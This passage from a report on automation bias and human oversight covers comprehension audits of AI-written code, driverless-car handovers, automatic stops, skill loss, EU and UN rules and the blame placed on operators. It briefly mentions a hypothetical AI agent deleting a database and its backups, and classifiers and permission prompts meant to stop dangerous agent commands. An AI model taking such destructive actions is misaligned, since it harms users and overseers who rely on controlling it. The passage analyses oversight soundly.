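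Reviewers can also become more suspicious while the checker is down. In the model, if the organisation with the best checker lets false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent, it initially catches 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5, but it also delays or rechecks much more sound work.

An organisation could measure verification capacity by planting known errors in otherwise verified work and counting how many of the errors people find without a checking tool. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would detect a large shortfall, but not the loss from a single period. They propose a trial that would give teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly test how well they find errors without it. They have not yet run the trial, so their account remains a theory.

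### Do researchers understand what their AI has written?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether the people responsible for this work understand it.

Auditors would choose a piece of research or software, study it, and question its contributors at short notice in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis examination. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to explain how it works and why the team built it that way. If no one could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone could.

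A company would not have to audit everything. If a share *f* of projects would fail and auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. Audits are therefore better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

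To show that the problem is real, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code reviews in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 per cent of the original rate for code that showed signs of AI use and 46 per cent for other code. Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but have far more to read. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can understand code and have nothing to say about it.

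Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to make people check more carefully in advance. They cite experimental evidence from Mosier and colleagues (1996) that people who feel accountable for their decisions verify more and show less automation bias. But they acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with these audits, and they call for a pilot at a leading AI company. The pilot would need to test whether teams that pass go on to catch more faults, because a person can explain a design well and still overlook an error in the code.

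### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well experiments or field studies support them. Those at the top are supported by controlled experiments that measured people's mistakes, not just how much they checked or how quickly they answered an alert.

| Remedy | Best evidence | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Making people think before they accept an answer | Experiment with 199 people | They accepted fewer wrong suggestions |
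| Short returns to manual control | Flight-simulation experiment | They caught more of the automation's failures |
| Frequent test cases with feedback | Laboratory search experiments | They missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms |
| Training with failures | Experiment with 24 people | They checked more |
| Scheduled practice | Studies of skill loss and comparisons of pilots | Pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately |
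| Alerts and lockouts | 14 drivers over a month, with no comparison group | Fewer alerts escalated, but drivers triggered more of them |
| Minimum verification capacity; comprehension audits | No trials yet | Unknown |

A remedy can rank low and still be important. Practice is the only remedy that restores a lost skill, and there is strong evidence that skills fade without it. But no trial has shown that a particular practice schedule keeps people skilled enough to take over.

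None of these studies showed that a remedy reduced harm in ordinary use, such as crashes, missed cancers or deleted databases. Serious failures are too rare to measure in a small experiment. Carmakers could run larger ones, because they can change their alerts through software updates. A company could introduce stricter driver monitoring in a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare insurance claims between the two halves a year later.

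## Should safety depend on a person taking over?

Alerts, practice and training can make people better at taking over from a machine, but safety still depends on what they do in a few seconds. Some people think safety should depend on this, as long as the person is capable enough. Others would rather build machines that never need a person to take over suddenly, or let people lose a skill once a machine does the task well enough.

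### Keeping a capable person in charge

Machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and a person can sometimes deal with these failures. The day before the Lion Air crash, the crew flying the same aircraft worked out how to stop MCAS, even though Boeing had not told pilots about it.

People are also a useful backup because they do not all fail at once. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica argue in *When Not to Automate* (2026) that AI systems tend to fail together in new or ambiguous conditions. A company that removes the staff who could carry on without AI therefore becomes more fragile. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of robotaxi crashes, describes a possible example from April 2026, when the Apollo Go robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, appeared to shut down suddenly. Its cars stopped all over the city, including on motorways, and several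 crashes seem to have followed.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. When a machine refuses someone a loan, the applicant needs a person who can explain the decision and change it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that European regulators do not accept a token human check of such decisions. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the evidence. The article argues that this knowledge fades as the machine takes over the work, and that organisations should therefore make reviewers practise without the machine and prove that they can overrule it.

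Machines now outperform experts at some of the tasks that experts might supervise. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, experts score about 65 per cent and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum. If the expert and the model make mistakes independently, then in 100 questions the expert would correctly answer about four of the six that the model gets wrong, but would get wrong about 33 of the 94 that it gets right. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would make the results much worse, so a useful supervisor has to recognise when the model is wrong.

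Accountability also does not require anyone to take over in an emergency. A carmaker can explain a fault, compensate the victims and correct the software even if no one was in the driver's seat. The stronger reason to keep a person ready to take over is that they may still be able to act when the machine cannot.

### Why Google dropped the handover

In 2012 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had cars that could drive themselves in a single motorway lane. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google employees from outside the team tried the cars on their way to work. The employees signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. One of them still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so that he could charge his phone.

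*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that videos of Google's autopilot tests showed people napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said it was hard for them to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that would never need a person to step in.

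Neither account gives the number of testers or how often they looked away, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the story because it sells driverless rides. It also wanted to offer transport to people who cannot drive. Volvo's track experiments are much better evidence that drivers trust a car too quickly, while Google's tests mainly explain why one company stopped trying to correct this.

Waymo (2020) describes the design it chose instead. If the main computer fails, a second one takes over and stops the car. The steering and brakes also have backups. Passengers can ask the car to pull over, but they never have to drive.

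Google still relied on people while developing its software. According to Fortune (2016), its test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. Google replayed these events in a simulator and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not taken over. Its software would have been at fault in ten of those 13. So trained people whose only job was to watch the car did prevent collisions. Such incidents became rarer as the software improved, with five in 370,000 miles of driving in 2015.

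Waymo estimates, from data up to the end of 2025, that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but Understanding AI found them consistent with its review of 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Other road users seemed to be at fault in most of the crashes it reviewed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

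The same approach can work for AI agents. Anthropic's classifier can block dangerous commands without relying on a person to notice the danger, and it blocked far more of them than human testers did.

### When a safe stop is not safe

An automatic stop can cause a crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo not ready for motorways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles got past safely. After 2 minutes 18 seconds, an SUV tried to go round the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

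Understanding AI found that when a Waymo's behaviour may have contributed to a crash, the car had usually been too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. But moving after a crash can do more harm. In 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

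On US 101, a person in the driving seat would have had more than two minutes to drive the car off the motorway, which would not have required quick reactions or unusual skill. People may therefore be most useful after an automatic stop, when they have time to look around and work out what to do.

An automatic stop also works only if the car detects the problem. If a driverless car fails to recognise a broken-down van, nobody is there to brake. The design is safer than human driving only if such failures are rarer than drivers' mistakes. The machine must also be able to reach a safe condition without help. A car can usually stop within seconds, but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land.

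### Letting a skill go

Keeping up a skill takes time, and people have already lost many skills to machines without much harm. The World Economic Forum gives the example of mental arithmetic, which calculators weakened over a generation. Not knowing how to drive doesn't endanger someone in a car they never have to drive. If driverless cars become safer than human drivers, making everyone practise driving could cause more deaths than it prevents.

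People can safely lose a skill only if they do not need it in an emergency or to judge the machine's work, and if they could relearn it before its absence did serious harm. This can be hard to predict. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It resumed the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellite signals.

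Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose a way for companies to make this decision. One step scores the risk of losing knowledge that experienced staff have but nobody has written down:

risk = 0.4 × (1 − *k*) + 0.3 × *i* + 0.3 × *m*.

Here *k* is how fully the company could write the knowledge down, *i* is how hard its loss would be to reverse, and *m* is how critical the knowledge is. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the risk is 0.70 or more, the company keeps the person. Otherwise, it checks how well it could cope with an AI failure, then the legal risks and the effect on public trust. It automates a role only if the role passes every check, and it reviews that decision every quarter.

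Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights and the limit by expert judgement. In one of their examples, a senior role scores only about 0.56 and so passes this step, even though it needs five years' experience and a lot of judgement, and errors in it have serious consequences. Another company might reasonably set the limit at 0.50 and keep the person. The score makes a company's reasoning easier to check, but nobody has shown that it predicts which losses of skill do harm.

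### Comparing the options with invented numbers

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a general method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Someone using it estimates how often each would miss a real failure and how often each would raise a false alarm. They also need to know how common failures are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, then for either option

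expected cost = *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm,

where *p* is the probability of a failure. The better choice is the one with the lower expected cost.

A similar but simpler calculation, with invented numbers, can compare the three positions. Suppose a person working alone causes harm once in 1,000 tasks, while a machine fails once in 10,000. A supervisor who has kept in practice prevents 90 per cent of the machine's failures from causing harm, and one who is out of practice prevents 30 per cent.

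| Who does the task | Machine failures per 100,000 tasks | Failures the supervisor recovers | Harm per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | None | None | 100 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Machine with an unpractised supervisor | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Machine with a practised supervisor | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Loss of skill makes the harm seven times greater, but the machine with an unpractised supervisor still causes 93 per cent less harm than the person alone. The two would cause equal harm only if the machine failed about once in 700 tasks. Since 70 per cent of those failures would do harm, harm would then occur once in 1,000 tasks, as it does with the person alone.

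The same calculation also supports removing the supervisor if engineers can make the machine reliable enough. A machine that failed once in 100,000 tasks would do as little harm alone as the original machine did with a practised supervisor. Depending on the task, it may be easier to make a machine ten times more reliable or to keep thousands of people in practice.

Practice can do harm too. If supervisors practise by doing real tasks alone, they will cause harm in one of every 1,000. Suppose they do a share *s* of the work this way and the machine does the rest under their supervision. Harm per 100,000 tasks is then

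100*s* + (1 − *s*).

This exceeds 7, the figure for the unpractised supervisor, when *s* is above about 6 per cent. If supervisors need more practice than that to keep their skills, they should do the extra practice on a simulator or with the machine checking their work.

### What the sum leaves out

The table's figures hold only if failures come one at a time. Suppose one practised person remotely supervises ten cars, and a shared fault makes them all fail together. If the supervisor can deal with only one car before the others do harm, they will prevent 0.9 accidents on average, instead of the nine they would prevent if the cars failed separately. A fleet-wide failure like the one in Wuhan can therefore overwhelm a supervisor who copes well with ordinary faults.

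The supervisor and the machine may also struggle with the same cases. Fog that obscures the road for a car's cameras also makes it harder for a person to see. Supervisors who recover control in 90 per cent of ordinary training exercises might succeed much less often in the conditions that cause most real failures.

All harms count equally in the table, which can hide rare disasters. If one in 1,000 of the machine's unrecovered failures were a disaster 20,000 times as bad as an ordinary accident, the average unrecovered failure would be about 21 times as harmful as before. The machine would then score 147 with an unpractised supervisor, worse than the person's 100, and 21 with a practised one. With the unpractised supervisor, such a disaster would happen about once in 14 million tasks, so a trial of a million tasks would probably not include one.

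Supervisors also sometimes interfere when the machine is right. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method includes these false alarms, but the table leaves them out. If the unpractised supervisor intervened wrongly once in 10,000 tasks and half of these interventions did harm, the total would rise from 7 to 12 harms per 100,000 tasks, and the machine would be safer without a supervisor.

### What the rules require

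The rules for cars have begun to rely less on the driver's reactions. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. While the system is on, the car must deal with every situation itself, including failures and obstacles such as a broken-down van. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

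When the system reaches its limits, it issues a take-over request and turns off any film or game on the car's own screens. It keeps driving during the transition. If the driver does not take over, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared, roughly half as hard as in an emergency stop.

The original rule applied only up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023 and added provisions for changing lanes. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the 10 seconds and another 160 metres while braking. A driver who responds slowly no longer leaves the car without control, but the car may stop on a motorway, where another inattentive driver could hit it.

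In June 2026 a UN forum also adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers, who can change the design, must have audited procedures for managing safety and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road.

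The EU's AI Act relies more on individual supervisors. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires companies to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's online edition, *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. If a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

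Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 14 is also one of the few laws to name automation bias. It requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much, since warnings did little for the drivers in Volvo's experiments. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum amount of practice, so a company could provide a clear display, a warning about bias and a stop button, and still have an overseer who misses most of the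 system's mistakes.

### Who gets the blame?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person is also easier to blame than the agency or the company that sold the software.

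Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. If Anthropic had proposed its permission prompts to such an agency, the finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands would have been strong evidence against the prompts.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, which many people blamed on the pilots although the cockpit's design had also misled the crew.

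The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely, but an attentive safety driver might well have prevented the death. It was fair to blame the driver, but it would have been unfair to treat her inattention as the whole explanation, since Uber could have predicted it.

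A fairer way to assign blame is to ask what an ordinary, attentive person could have done with the same time and information. Under that test, someone who had nine seconds to stop an AI agent from deleting a database would probably escape blame, but the company that gave the agent access to the database and its backups would not.

### London's safety drivers

London is now testing how well people supervise self-driving taxis. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in 15 self-driving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reports that each car must have a supervisor on board because the authorities do not yet allow fully driverless cars there.

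According to an article from Bangor University, no vehicle has completed the approval process for driverless passenger services, and Transport for London has not published the guidance that operators need. Safety drivers may therefore stay in the cars for some time. One question in the article is whether supervising these cars will become a skilled occupation or only be a temporary job. The article also applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to the drivers.

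A safety driver in London is in some ways better placed than someone supervising a car on a motorway. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, so there is plenty to watch. Speeds are also lower. At 20 mph, a common limit in London, a car travels about 24 metres in the average take-over time, less than a third of the distance at 70 mph. But a pedestrian can step out much closer than that, and the safety driver then has little chance of reacting before the car does.

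Supervising is also their job, as it was for Google's test drivers, who did prevent collisions. But having that job doesn't guarantee that someone will pay attention. In January 2026, a safety driver for the US company May Mobility fell asleep in Atlanta with one hand resting on the steering wheel. Understanding AI reports that the driver's hand stopped the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. The crash would probably not have happened if the driving seat had been empty.

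It is not yet clear who would answer for a self-driving car's crash in London. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make a company responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives, and will protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. Today's safety drivers presumably lack this protection, since none of their cars is approved. They could become the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes if a car makes an error too suddenly for them to respond.

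Uber and Wayve could show how much the safety drivers contribute by publishing how often they take over and, as Google did, an estimate from simulations of how many of those takeovers prevented a collision. They would also need to report the errors that safety drivers missed, including those that did no harm. There is a good case for keeping safety drivers while the software improves if they catch most of the serious errors, but if they miss most of them, their presence is a poor reason to let the cars carry passengers.
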